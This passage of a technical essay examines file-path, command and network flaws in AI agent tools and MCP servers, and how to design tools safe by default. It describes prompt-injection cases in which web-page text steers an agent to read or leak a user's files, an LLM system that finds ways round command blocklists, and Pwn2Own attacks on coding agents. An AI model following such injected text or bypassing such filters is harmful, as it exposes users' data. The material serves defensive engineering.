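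Canonical disclosed 44 CVEs in April 2026. Funk (2026) reproduces their descriptions in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, and at least nine describe a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by corrode, a firm that trains Rust programmers, lists race conditions involving file paths as the largest group of bugs in the audit.

The `install` command, which copies a file into place, is typical. The Rust version deleted whatever was at the destination and then created a new file there by name. Between the two steps, anyone who could write to that directory could put a symbolic link there, and the command would write through it, possibly with an administrator's rights. The repaired version asks the kernel to create the file only if nothing, not even a broken link, already has that name. Cursor's fallback for new files could safely have made the same request.

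Races were not the only mistakes that the Rust commands shared with agent tools.

| Mistake | In the Rust commands | In agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| comparing a path's text | `chmod` protected the top directory only under its usual name | Anthropic's file server accepted a sibling directory |
| using a name twice | `install` deleted a file, then created another by name | OpenClaw looked up a host name twice |
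| losing an error | a recursive `chmod` reported success if the last file had succeeded | Anthropic's file server discarded its own refusal |
| protecting one part only | the module against link races worked only on Linux | OpenClaw's guard left out the image tool |

GNU's programmers avoid the text comparison by having the kernel identify the file. Write d(p) for the number of the storage device that holds p, and i(p) for the file's own number on that device, called its inode number. Then

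p and q are the same file exactly when d(p) = d(q) and i(p) = i(q).

With this test, the spelling of the path doesn't matter. Funk, who works on GNU coreutils and comments on Hacker News as collinfunk, prefers it to corrode's rule of resolving paths before comparing them. They disagree only slightly, because corrode also recommends using the numbers to compare any two paths.

corrode blames Rust's standard library for these mistakes by experienced programmers. Its most convenient functions take a path and look it up again on every call. It also has functions that work from an open directory, but Rust programmers have to look for them, whereas C programmers use them by habit. collinfunk agrees that the Rust functions make such races "far too easy" to write. Node.js has a similar problem with `path.resolve`, which sounds as if it follows links but doesn't. So some of the old knowledge was in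 the programming interfaces that people habitually used, and they lost it when they changed language.

Testing recovers only part of what was lost. The uutils project now runs GNU's own test suite against its commands, which should catch many differences in behaviour. A race condition is much harder to catch this way, because the command works correctly unless another program interferes at the right moment.

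The rewrite also improved memory safety. The audit found no buffer overflows or other memory errors in the Rust commands, while corrode lists nine memory errors and crashes that GNU's developers have fixed since 2021. The 113 issues were found by a commissioned audit. Without a similar audit of the GNU versions, we can't tell from that number how much worse the Rust versions were.

Canonical reported in April that most of the issues had been resolved, but it kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the races. Funk still found three of the published flaws in a fully updated copy of that release. Funk admits that working on the rival project may bias any judgement of their severity. By 11 November 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35354* (2026) listed fixes for one of the `mv` races in 26.04 and 26.10.

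The comparison with uutils only partly fits agent tools. The uutils developers had an original to compare with, while the developers of Anthropic's file server were not replacing an older file server for models. The closest parallels are command filters and address checks, which are partial rewrites. A command filter reimplements some of the shell, and an address check reimplements some of the network library. Both leave out details that the original handles.

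Developers keep writing such filters anyway. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model proposes ways around a command blocklist and a sandbox tests them. ShellSieve's developers tried it on 1,709 blocklists from GitHub, and between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass.

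### What the protocol asks of developers

MCP standardises the messages between an agent and its tools. These messages carry paths and web addresses as text, and the server's code determines whether to act on them. A server can therefore follow the message format and still open any file on the disk.

The Model Context Protocol project does publish good advice. Its *Security Best Practices* recommends blocking private addresses, checking every redirect and considering whether to pin the result of a lookup. It also warns developers not to write their own address checks, because attackers use spellings that "custom parsers often miss". In OpenClaw's February flaw, a custom check missed such a spelling.

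But this advice concerns addresses that the agent's side fetches while logging in to a server. Tools that fetch web pages have the same problem, and their developers have to realise that the advice applies there too. It also says that clients running on a server must consider SSRF and adopt suitable protections, but only that they "SHOULD" block private addresses.

Rashidi finds a similar separation in research. The paper sorts 39 papers on the security of agents' actions into 17 categories and concludes that work on check-then-use races and work on MCP threats proceed separately, although both study the same problem. The evidence for this is weak, since one category contains two papers and the other four. The official guidance also describes DNS rebinding as a time-of-check to time-of-use issue, so the two topics have been connected at least once.

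MCP can't be the main cause, because only two of the five groups of cases involve MCP servers. The other three involve the coding assistants' file tools, the command filters and OpenClaw's web tools, which are part of the agents themselves. Claude Code's own code had the same prefix error as the MCP file server.

Perhaps developers copied their mistakes from Anthropic's examples, which are meant to be copied. Anthropic's *Security Policy* rules out bug bounties for flaws in the examples, so researchers have less reason to examine code that other people will reuse.

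Still, the evidence that flaws were copied is weak, since Eve found the unchecked search in only one of a handful of file servers. Copying can also spread a repair if people copy the newer version.

The official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for building MCP programs in different languages, have a process for coordinating fixes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether the others have the same flaw, so that they can release fixes together. But the developer of an independent server has to notice the advisory, recognise the mistake and check their own code for it.

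### Disagreement over whose job safety is

Some companies first rejected a report and later released a fix, as Anthropic did with the Git server and Cursor did with its link flaw.

These disagreements explain why some flaws lasted. The first report on the Git server, for example, was closed for a month. They do not explain why programmers introduced the flaws.

Anthropic's decisions about Claude Code are fairly consistent, though. Anthropic holds itself responsible for what happens before the user answers the question about trusting a directory, and gives the user much more of the responsibility afterwards. It fixed two flaws that could be exploited before the user answered, both of which Rashidi checked against the US government's vulnerability database. CVE-2025-59536 let Claude Code run a project's code, and CVE-2026-21852 let a malicious project extract data, including the user's Anthropic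 access keys. Anthropic rejected Wiz's report about a link in a directory that the user had already trusted.

The organisers of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with cash prizes, used a different rule for which attacks counted. They added a category for coding agents at the Berlin event in 2026. Entrants could use a malicious repository, web page or media file as long as the attack worked during a common use of the agent. The organisers excluded attacks that needed a mode without permissions, and those that only persuaded the model to produce bad text. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendors already knew about.

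### OX Security, Anthropic and the launch command

The clearest dispute about responsibility came in April 2026. In MCP's stdio mode, used for servers on the user's own computer, the agent's side starts the server as a program and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. The command that starts the server normally comes from a configuration file.

The official MCP SDKs run whatever command they receive, whether or not it starts an MCP server. If an application lets outsiders influence that command, they can run programs on the machine. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in MCP itself. The company says it executed commands on six live platforms and got a malicious test server into nine of 11 MCP registries.

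OX Security's estimate of the damage is harder to assess. The company cites more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. But downloads don't measure exposed installations, and an installation is at risk only if somebody untrusted can influence the launch command. The list of ten CVEs contains only nine different numbers because two products share one. Three of the ten products had a patch. OX Security also has a commercial interest, since its products now detect the pattern.

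Anthropic declined to change the protocol. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's security software, quotes the company's reply to OX: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." The MCP maintainers state in their security policy that the stdio mode "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once someone starts it. Cantina, a security company, quotes notes from the maintainers' meeting of 31 March 2026 that equate stdio with "arbitrary local binary execution".

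Other developers agreed with Anthropic. According to flyingpenguin, FastMCP's developers replied that they didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, LangChain's said that application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input, and Cursor's pointed out that the user has to accept a configuration change.

Anthropic is right about the basic mechanism. Something has to run a command to start a local program, and the program can't answer messages until it is running. The command therefore runs before the opening exchange of messages can confirm that the program is an MCP server. flyingpenguin objects to this order, and ARMO, another security company, notes that the caller gets an error even though the command has already run. The serious mistake is letting a stranger choose the command, and the application's developer makes it. flyingpenguin more or less concedes this for LangFlow,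 a tool meant for local use. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet.

OX has a good answer, which is that so many developers made the same mistake. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes its researchers as saying, "Developers are not security engineers". Telling developers to sanitise a launch command is not much help if careful ones fail at it. OX's best example is Flowise, a program for building AI applications. Its developers had followed the advice to check the input, permitting only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got past the filter by using an option of a permitted program, another case of argument injection.

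The same example counts against one of OX's proposals, which was to include an allowlist of commands in the SDKs. People often start MCP servers through launchers such as `npx`, which run other programs. An allowlist that includes these launchers has Flowise's problem, and one that omits them blocks a large share of legitimate servers.

Two of the other proposals look better. One would have the SDKs run only commands declared in advance in a manifest, which helps if outsiders can't edit the manifest. The other would make developers switch on a setting with an alarming name before they could build a launch command from changing input. This would warn developers as they wrote the risky line, though it wouldn't stop anyone determined. OX also asked for signed manifests in the registries. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all of these proposals and changed its documentation, which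 now recommends caution with stdio.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) places one firm requirement on the agent's side. A program that offers one-click setup of a local server must show the user the whole command, identify it as dangerous, and wait for approval. This protects people at a screen to the extent that they read the warning. It doesn't protect an application on a server that accepts its configuration over the network, because nobody sees the warning. The requirement may not be enough even for desktop editors. OX Security lists five coding tools as vulnerable, and the attack on one of them, Windsurf, needed no action from the user.

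### Speed, and the number of places to check

Agent developers release software quickly, and researchers examine it just as quickly. Tracebit reported Gemini CLI's flaw two days after the product came out. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, before it had a settled way of handling security reports. Suwansathit and colleagues divide its 470 advisories into three waves:

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
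|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

The second wave arrived while the maintainers were still merging repairs from the first, so haste is a good explanation for OpenClaw's narrow repairs.

Haste is a poor explanation for the bug in Anthropic's Git server, because a public complaint about the ignored setting stayed open for months. AI companies are also not the only ones that release software first and audit it later. Canonical deliberately made the Rust commands the default in Ubuntu 25.10 to get as much real-world testing as possible before the long-term release. Zellic's audit began later, in December 2025.

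How a program arranges its checks may matter more than the speed of release. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's main structural weakness is that it checks trust separately in each layer and at each place in the code that calls a sensitive function. For example, the code for each of its 15 messaging platforms has its own check on who may give orders.

A small calculation shows why this is risky. Suppose a programmer gets the check wrong in any one place with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one faulty place among n is

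1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that a check is faulty, is 5%, then 15 separate checks have a 54% chance of including at least one fault, compared with 5% for a single shared check. The 5% is made up, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Real ones aren't, and programmers repeated the same error about display names across several of OpenClaw's platforms. But the risk still grows with the number of separate checks, because each new feature adds another place where a programmer can forget one. This fits the cases in which a good check protected one tool but not its neighbour.

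A shared check has a drawback, because an error in it affects every tool that relies on it. When OpenClaw's address guard missed some address ranges, every tool that called the guard had the same flaw, and one repair to the guard fixed them all.

### Code written by models

AI models now write much of the world's new software, so they may also be reintroducing old bugs. OX's researchers told ITPro that AI-assisted coding lets people with little technical expertise release software in unprecedented quantities. If so, the number of flawed tools would rise even if models wrote code as safely as people do.

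The case records don't show whether models write this code less safely than people do, because advisories don't identify who or what wrote the faulty code. Researchers could compare the two fairly by asking people and models to write the same file tool, without mentioning security, and counting the flaws in each set.

The developers of the Rust commands, whom corrode describes as "people who knew what they were doing", made the same kinds of mistake, so these bugs don't require AI authorship. A model that learned from ordinary code could easily pick up the same habit of calling the most convenient function, though that is a guess.

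### When the model knows about the flaw

Current models can explain path traversal and symbolic links, but in the cases so far this knowledge rarely protected the tool, because nothing connected it to the decision.

Claude detected the problem too late in Beber's test and in time in Wiz's, but the tool layer did not use this information in either test, so the file tools behaved as they would have without it.

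Security knowledge can also go unused while someone is writing a tool. When a maintainer of Anthropic's Git server asked Claude which way of staging files made for tidier code, Claude answered in those terms and did not mention that one of the two options contained a path flaw.

A model explicitly told to avoid a flaw may still have no safe action to choose. Lilienthal and Hong tested such instructions with GPT-4o. Before the agent planned a task, their software rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. The number of tasks with a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53 out of 66. Lilienthal and Hong attributed the small effect to the requests, which were so specific that they left the planner little choice.

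The design of the tools may be another reason. One of the instructions for the rewriting was to have actions check the state again at the moment of execution. If reading and writing are separate tools, that check is a separate tool call, and the state can change before the next call. Suppose Ana's agent confirms that her calendar is free at noon and then books lunch. Checking again just before booking shortens the gap, but the agent can't check and book in a single step unless somebody has written a tool that does both.

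A model's judgement can help when the tool layer acts on it. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier decides whether a command runs.

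## Designing file, command and fetch tools that are safe by default

Classifiers and ordinary path checks both have to classify each request correctly. Developers can avoid relying on some of these decisions by designing a tool so that a model cannot express the dangerous request. Suppose Ana's agent has a tool that prints her recipes, and its only argument is a type size of small, medium or large. Text on a stranger's web page cannot make that tool open her letters, even though its developer never wrote a check.

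Write T for the set of requests that a tool's interface can express, and S for the set that its developer is willing to carry out. If an argument is free text, T is usually much larger than S, and the tool's code has to recognise and reject the difference. A fully safe interface would have

T ⊆ S,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Few useful tools get that far. But a developer can shrink the difference, and leave what remains to one well-tested piece of code instead of writing a new check in every tool.

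Hardy's capabilities work on this principle. A model can't hold a file descriptor itself, because a tool call is only text. The tool layer can hold the descriptor instead and let the model select it by a label such as "recipes".

The advice on making these tools safe by default predates most agents. In May 2024 CISA and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate path traversal bugs entirely, for example by naming stored files with random identifiers instead of text from users. Their July alert on command injection recommended library functions that keep a command separate from its arguments. Google's security engineers have reported that cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser, became rare in applications whose frameworks accept only page content of a type known to be safe. Google was describing its own web software, so its report is only indirect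 evidence about agent tools.

Developers of agent tools fix these bugs in different ways. Of the 41 repairs to MCP servers that Shi and colleagues examined, 19 used a safer implementation, 17 cleaned up the input, three removed the feature and two isolated it.

### Three ways to stay inside a directory

A file tool that should stay inside Ana's recipes directory can enforce the limit in three ways. It can compare the text of the requested path with the directory's path. It can find the canonical path, check that it is inside the directory, and then open the file by name. Or it can open the recipes directory once, keep the descriptor (also called a directory handle), and open each file relative to it under a rule that forbids leaving the directory.

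The second design still leaves the interval between check and use that Bishop and Dilger described. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), an article on Go, describes a race that is less obvious than a swapped link. Someone moves a directory while the kernel is looking up a path that goes down into it and then back up, so the steps up start from the directory's new location.

If the kernel supports it, the tool can pass a directory handle and have the kernel apply the rule as it looks up each part of the path. The tool gets back either an open file or an error, so it never holds an approved path that could change before the file is opened.

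| What the request reaches | Text comparison | Canonical path, then open by name | Open from a directory handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sibling directory with a longer name | depends on the comparison | refused, if whole components are compared | refused |
| a letter, through a symbolic link | allowed | refused | refused |
| a letter, through a link swapped in after the check | allowed | allowed | refused |
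| a letter, through a hard link | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| another disk that an administrator attached inside the directory | allowed | allowed | allowed, unless the tool forbids it |

Some guides still teach the first design. *Building Secure MCP Servers*, a guide from Snyk, which sells security-testing tools, recommends a path function that includes the separator missing from Anthropic's file server. But the function doesn't resolve symbolic links, so a link in the permitted directory that points outside it would pass the check.

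Go has had a standard function for checking the text of a path, `filepath.IsLocal`, since version 1.20. Neil considers such checks sufficient when attackers have no access to the local file system. Coding agents rarely meet that condition, because the projects they work on come with their own symbolic links.

### Directory handles in Linux, Go and Rust

Linux has had the necessary kernel call since version 5.6. The manual page *openat2(2)* describes an option called `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which makes the kernel refuse any lookup that leaves the chosen directory. Write D for the directory and x₁, …, xₙ for the places the lookup passes through, including the targets of links. The file opens only if

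xᵢ is inside D for every i from 1 to n.

A canonical-path check tests only the final location. The kernel tests every step, so it also rejects a path that leaves the directory and comes back.

The call also returns different errors for an escape and a missing file, so a program that creates new files can tell them apart, which the file server's `catch` block did not do. If a directory moves during the lookup and the kernel can't confirm that a `..` step stayed inside the allowed directory, the call returns an error and the program can try again. The call also rejects options it doesn't recognise, whereas the older `openat` ignores them. If a program requests a protection the kernel lacks, the call therefore fails instead of opening the file without it.

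`RESOLVE_BENEATH` refuses every absolute link, even one that leads back into the same directory, which will annoy some users. It allows access to other disks mounted inside the directory unless the program adds a second option. The standard C library has no function for the call, so most developers will use it only through another library.

Kernel developers have also made mistakes here. FreeBSD, another Unix system, had an option of this kind, but a bug made it "effectively insecure", according to the manual page. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one that works like the Linux version.

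Go's developers added this approach to the standard library in version 1.24. A program opens a directory as an `os.Root` and uses its methods to read, create or delete files. The methods follow symbolic links that stay inside the directory and return an error for those that lead outside it. As a rule of thumb, Neil says that code joining a fixed directory to an externally supplied file name should probably use `os.Root` instead.

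Neil also says not to use it in a command-line program that writes to a location chosen by its user. Such a program should accept any path, because the user is trusted. But when an agent's model supplies the location, the same program needs the restriction.

The Rust library cap-std has a type named `Dir`. Sunfishcode's *Introducing cap-std, a capability-based version of the Rust standard library* explains it with a function that writes a greeting to a temporary directory. With Rust's usual functions, a crafted file name could send the greeting elsewhere. In the cap-std version, the caller passes in a `Dir`, and a file name that leads outside that directory causes an error. The library uses `openat2` where it can and otherwise opens the path one part at a time.

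cap-std also makes exceptions easy to find. Any function that opens a location from a plain string needs an extra argument called `AmbientAuthority`, so a reviewer can search the code for that word. This is more practical than looking for forgotten checks. However, sunfishcode stresses that the library is not a sandbox, because other code in the same program can still call Rust's ordinary file functions.

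Safe file access is harder to build in JavaScript, which matters because Anthropic's file server and OpenClaw both run on Node.js. Neil notes that the Node.js file functions include no equivalent of `openat`. Even Go's `os.Root` is vulnerable to link races when a developer compiles a Go program to run on Node.js.

OpenClaw has its own Node.js library, fs-safe, which gives every tool the same `root()` boundary. According to its README, the usual path-prefix test merely "validates a string". OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* says the library uses a helper program written for each operating system, and some operations can fall back to JavaScript when the helper is missing. Users on an unusual platform may therefore get weaker protection without noticing.

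Where the kernel can't apply the rule, a tool can open the file and then check its descriptor. OpenClaw's maintainers did this to fix a race in the code that read files for a sandbox. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* reports that version 2026.4.22 checks the descriptor before returning any of the file's contents.

### Hard links, and bugs in the safe libraries

A directory handle doesn't protect against hard links. If Ana's recipes directory contains a hard link to a letter, the letter is in that directory under a second name, so the lookup never leaves the directory. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) records this flaw in OpenClaw installations that restricted file tools to the workspace, a setting that is off by default. A tool can refuse every file with more than one name, but it would then also refuse files that some package managers hard-link to save disk space.

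Hard links can also undermine permissions on individual files. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, lets its user grant read-only access to some files. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), Wasmtime checked the permissions of directories but not of files when a program renamed a file or created a hard link. A program could then overwrite a file it was only supposed to read.

The comments in the source code of `os.Root` (Go, 2024) list further limits. Its methods don't block device files or Linux's `/proc` files, which describe running programs. The method that creates symbolic links doesn't check where a new link points, so a file tool that offered it could leave a link to be followed by a program that doesn't check links. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands once created links that the unsandboxed process then followed. The simplest fix is not to give the model a tool for creating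 links.

The safe libraries have had bugs of their own, several of them in 2026:

| Library | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| `os.Root` | a path that ended in a slash could follow a final link out of the directory | Go 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 |
| `os.Root` | a race when changing a file's permissions | Go 1.25.9 and 1.26.2 |
| `os.Root` | listing a directory could reveal the size and date of an outside file | a 2026 repair |
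| cap-std | some reserved device names on Windows got through | 3.4.1 |

The slash flaw, described in Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), is the most serious of the three in Go because it let a program open files outside its permitted directory. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* traces it to an option that should stop the kernel from following a final link but didn't when the path ended in a slash. Wasmtime had a flaw with the same trigger, which RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* scores at 8.8. Exploiting the permissions race requires high privileges and good timing, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-32282* (2026). The listing flaw exposed no file contents, according to the repair description in Go's *os*. On Windows, the device names that RustSec lists for cap-std could give a program access to printers and modems.

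So a developer who adopts one of these libraries still has to install updates. Each Go program contains its own copy of the standard library, so someone has to rebuild and release every affected tool. Even so, Go's developers fixed the slash flaw once, whereas the many projects with their own path checks have to find and fix each mistake separately.

A shared library helps only the tools that use it. OSV's *CVE-2026-35658* (2026) reports that, until version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw's image tool ignored the workspace limit that its other file tools enforced. The same tool had skipped the address guard a month earlier. An automatic code check can catch such omissions by rejecting any direct call to the ordinary file functions, as sunfishcode suggests for Rust, whose standard code checker can search for such calls.

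### Commands as named operations

An agent's shell tool accepts a line of text that can contain almost any command. For common jobs, a developer can replace it with named operations, such as "list files", "search text" and "show changes". Each operation has typed fields, such as a yes-or-no choice or a number between 1 and 100. None of the fields accepts program options. The tool's code then builds the list of arguments and starts the program without a shell.

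Developers of database servers face the same choice. Snyk found several MCP servers that tried to enforce read-only access by checking whether a query began with SELECT. That failed because a SELECT query can call functions that do more than read. Snyk's better suggestions are a fixed set of named queries for which the model supplies only the values, and a database account that has permission only to read. The account's limits still apply if the developer makes a mistake in the named queries.

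Values from the model can still cause argument injection, so Trail of Bits recommends putting the end-of-options marker, `--`, before them. Suppose Ana tags her vegetarian recipes with "-v" and asks her agent to find them. Without the marker, the search program `grep` reads the tag as an option that selects the lines that don't match, instead of searching for the tag. Trail of Bits's sample search command also sets an option that makes the program take the search text literally instead of as a pattern.

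The end-of-options marker is easy to miss. Snyk's corrected example, which looks up a software package, avoids the shell and passes the package name as a separate argument, but it omits the marker, so a name that begins with a hyphen could still be read as an option. Snyk advises developers to check names against the package registry's naming rules, but the example doesn't do this.

The right marker also depends on the program that receives it. In Git, `--` separates revisions from file names, so Git would treat a revision placed after it as a file name. Git uses a different marker, `--end-of-options`, to end the list of options. No marker helps with a program such as `sed`, because the permitted argument is itself a list of instructions. A safer editing tool would take the old text and the new text as separate fields and make the replacement in its own code.

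Checking that a value refers to a real object is a stronger safeguard than checking its spelling. Anthropic's repaired Git server looks up each revision before using it. A developer could also pass Git the identifier that the lookup returns, so that the model's text never reaches the final command. A commit's identifier contains only digits and the letters a to f, so it can't begin with a hyphen.

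Sometimes a tool doesn't need to run another program. Snyk points out that a tool can request package information directly from the registry instead of running the package manager.

A drawback of named operations is that the model can do only what the developer anticipated. They also can't make a project's tests or build scripts safe. The project's own code determines what those do, so an agent that has to run them needs a sandbox.

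### One route to the network

A general web-fetching tool can't satisfy T ⊆ S, because its users expect it to open any public page and a model can always write a private address. The developer can still put the decision in one place and make every tool use it. A request then goes through five steps:

1. A standard parser splits the address into its parts. Later steps use those parts and never go back to the original text, which another parser might read differently.
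2. If there is an allowlist, the tool compares the whole host name with each entry. `docs.python.org` matches only itself.
3. The tool looks up the host name once and converts every address it receives to a number. If any is in a forbidden range, it refuses.
4. It connects to one of the addresses it has just checked.
5. If the server answers with a redirect, the tool treats the new address as a new request and returns to the first step, up to a fixed number of times.

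Write Aᵢ for the set of addresses from the single lookup at hop i, where the first hop is the original request and each redirect adds another. Write cᵢ for the address that the tool connects to and B for the forbidden set. The rule is

Aᵢ ∩ B = ∅ and cᵢ ∈ Aᵢ, for every hop i,

which means that none of the addresses is forbidden and that the connection uses one of them. OpenClaw's January flaw broke the second condition, because the tool looked up the name again before connecting.

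cap-std applies its file design to networks with a type called `Pool`, a set of permitted addresses. Code that receives a `Pool` can connect only to the addresses in it, at least through that library. This suits a tool that talks to a few known services. It suits a web-fetching tool less well, and sunfishcode describes the network part as being at a very early stage.

A browser needs different treatment because it makes its own connections. The developer can set it to send all its traffic through a small local proxy that follows the five steps. The proxy looks up the host name and connects, so requests triggered by clicks, scripts and redirects go through the same check as any other request.

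The fetch tool could also limit the model to selecting a numbered link from a page or search result, or an address that the user typed. The address check would still be necessary, because a hostile page could include a link to Ana's printer. But the model could no longer write an address that contained a line from one of her letters, which would close one route for leaking data. However, it also couldn't construct a legitimate address, such as the next page of a catalogue.

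### Asking about the real file, and stopping on errors

A tool that needs approval to edit a file should open it before asking, show the user its real path, and write through the same file descriptor once the user agrees.

However, opening a file can change it. In Go, the `Create` and `WriteFile` methods of `os.Root` empty an existing file as they open it, so a tool that used either before asking would erase the recipe before the user had agreed to the edit. The developer has to use `OpenFile` without the option that empties the file. The tool should create a new file only after the user has agreed, and only if nothing with that name exists by then.

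The descriptor keeps the tool on the right file, but other programs can still change the contents. If one edits the recipe while Ana is deciding, the tool should detect the difference and show her the change again.

When a check fails, the tool has to stop, which is easy to get wrong. Snyk describes an example in a documentation server for Mastra, a framework for building agents. The server's check detected a path outside the permitted directory, logged the attempt and returned "not found". The calling code treated this as an ordinary missing document and suggested nearby directories. It built those suggestions from the same forbidden path, revealing the names of directories that the check should have protected.

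Raising an error instead of returning "not found" would have stopped this, as long as no later code discarded the error. A directory handle gives more protection, because if the suggestion code had also used one, its attempt to list an outside directory would have failed.

### A search tool, redesigned

Suppose Ana's agent has a search tool that takes two pieces of free text, a path and a string of search options. The tool joins them into one command and runs it in a shell. Its developer could give it these fields instead:

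| Purpose | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| where to start | `path`, any text | `collection`, either "recipes" or "notes" |
| where to look within it | part of `path` | `folder`, a relative path |
| what to find | part of `options` | `text`, taken literally |
| how to search | part of `options` | `ignore_case`, yes or no |
| how much to return | part of `options` | `max_results`, from 1 to 100 |

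When the new tool starts, it opens Ana's two directories and keeps a handle for each. When a call arrives, the tool rejects it if any field is missing, unknown or of the wrong type. It then uses the label to select a handle. In Go, the internal function could have this form:

`search(root *os.Root, folder string, text string, ignoreCase bool, limit int)`

The function doesn't need the full path of Ana's recipes, so it doesn't receive it. It opens the requested folder through the handle, which gives it a second handle limited to that folder. It opens each file through the second handle, uses its own code to search for the text, and stops when it reaches the limit. If the library refuses a file, the function skips it and reports that it did.

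Passing the file names to a fast search program such as `grep` would undo much of the work, because the program would look up each name again without the restriction. If speed matters, the tool can open the file itself and send the search program its contents instead of its path, with the end-of-options marker before the search text.

| Earlier flaw | Why the new tool doesn't have it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's file server accepted a sibling directory | the tool doesn't compare the text of paths |
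| the same server discarded its own refusal | a failed opening leaves no file to read |
| Anthropic's Git server ignored the user's limit | a call can't name a different starting directory |
| iceener's file server searched through links | every file opens through the handle |
| an agent's search program read text as an option | the tool doesn't build a command line |
| command filters misread the shell | the tool doesn't use a shell |

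The new version still has the hard-link problem, and it needs a Go release with the repaired `os.Root`. It limits which files a search can reach, but it has no way to check whether Ana wanted the search. If a stranger's web page causes the model to look for her secret ingredient, the tool will find it, because her recipes are in a directory she chose to share.

The user also loses a little. The new tool can't search by date or with elaborate patterns, as the old one could, until its developer adds fields for them. Opening many nested folders this way is slower, as Neil acknowledges, though people who already wait seconds for a model's reply may not notice.

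### Warnings written for the model

All these designs require changing the tool's code. In July 2026, Shi and colleagues tested an alternative that changes only the tool description that the model reads. They had collected the descriptions of 1,856 MCP tools and found security guidance in only 7%. Most of the rest covered little more than what the tool did.

The SpellSmith system works in two stages. In the first, it uses a tool's name, description and arguments to guess which kinds of flaw the tool might have. It then adds a warning to the description that names the sensitive operation, the arguments that could carry untrusted text, the likely weaknesses and the requests to reject. The second stage, called reflection, happens just before a tool call runs. SpellSmith prompts the model to reconsider whether the call fits the user's purpose and whether the arguments look dangerous.

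They tested both stages on GPT-4o with the same malicious prompts for 130 tools as before. The percentages are the shares of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Description of the tool | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| original | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| with a general warning | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| with a warning about the wrong flaw | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| with a warning about the likely flaw | 6.7% | 0.04% |

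With both stages in place, an attack succeeded at least once for one of the 792 prompts (0.13%). Reflection alone stopped more attacks than the best description did.

In the third row of results, a warning about the wrong flaw worked much better than a general warning and nearly as well as one about the likely flaw. The warning's specificity may have mattered more than its accuracy. That would help developers, who don't know which flaws their tools have, but they would also need to know how often a model warned this way refuses ordinary work.

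The experiment can't answer that question, because every prompt was malicious. A model that refused all tool calls would have scored a perfect 0%. Before anyone relies on the method, researchers should repeat the experiment with harmless requests, such as converting a public web page or reading a recipe, and count how many the model wrongly refuses.

The results also depend on the model, so a developer would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, whereas a directory handle works the same way with any model. Warnings also don't stop someone who can call the server directly over a network, because those calls don't go through a model.

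Shi and colleagues intend SpellSmith partly for servers whose code is unavailable or hard to review. It could be a reasonable stopgap for these servers, since someone who depends on an abandoned one could add the warnings without waiting for its maintainer.

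## Limits enforced by the operating system

A redesigned tool can still have a bug, and a model can ignore a warning. The kernel can act as a second barrier, because every program has to go through it to open a file or a network connection. Suppose Ana uses the kernel to confine her file server to her recipes directory. If the server's path check wrongly accepts `recipes-private`, the kernel still blocks the server from opening anything there.

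Write A for the set of files that a tool's check accepts, and K for the set that the kernel allows the tool's process to open. The tool can reach only

A ∩ K.

Even if a bug such as a prefix error, an unresolved link or a discarded refusal makes the check accept every path, the tool can still reach only K.

However, K has to cover everything the tool does while it runs, whereas a check can treat each request differently. If Ana uses one server for both recipes and letters, K includes both, and only the server's own code can stop a request about recipes from reaching her letters.

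Kernel limits are especially useful for shell commands. A command filter has to predict what a command will do, but the kernel checks each file a program tries to open, however the command was written. The same limits apply to any program the command starts.

### Landlock, Seatbelt and containers

Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. The program first lists the kinds of access to control, such as reading or writing files. It then opens each permitted directory and adds a rule for everything beneath it. Once it switches the rules on, neither it nor any program it starts can remove them.

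A rule refers to an open directory rather than the text of a path, so it does not cover a sibling directory whose name begins with the same text, or the target of a symbolic link that leads elsewhere. A hard link inside the directory can still expose a file from outside it, as it can with a directory handle.

Landlock's network rules are much cruder. The example in the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* permits connections to port 443, which secure websites use, on any host. A developer can't use these rules to limit the connections to particular hosts.

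Older kernels support fewer kinds of rules. The Linux kernel documentation recommends that programs drop any restriction the running kernel can't enforce, so a program that follows this advice runs on more machines but protects some of them less. The `openat2` call instead fails if the kernel can't enforce a requested restriction.

On macOS, a program can run a command under Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox, with a profile that lists what the command may do. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes six ready-made profiles. The default restricts writes to the project directory but leaves most files readable and the network open. The strictest also limits reads and sends network traffic through a proxy.

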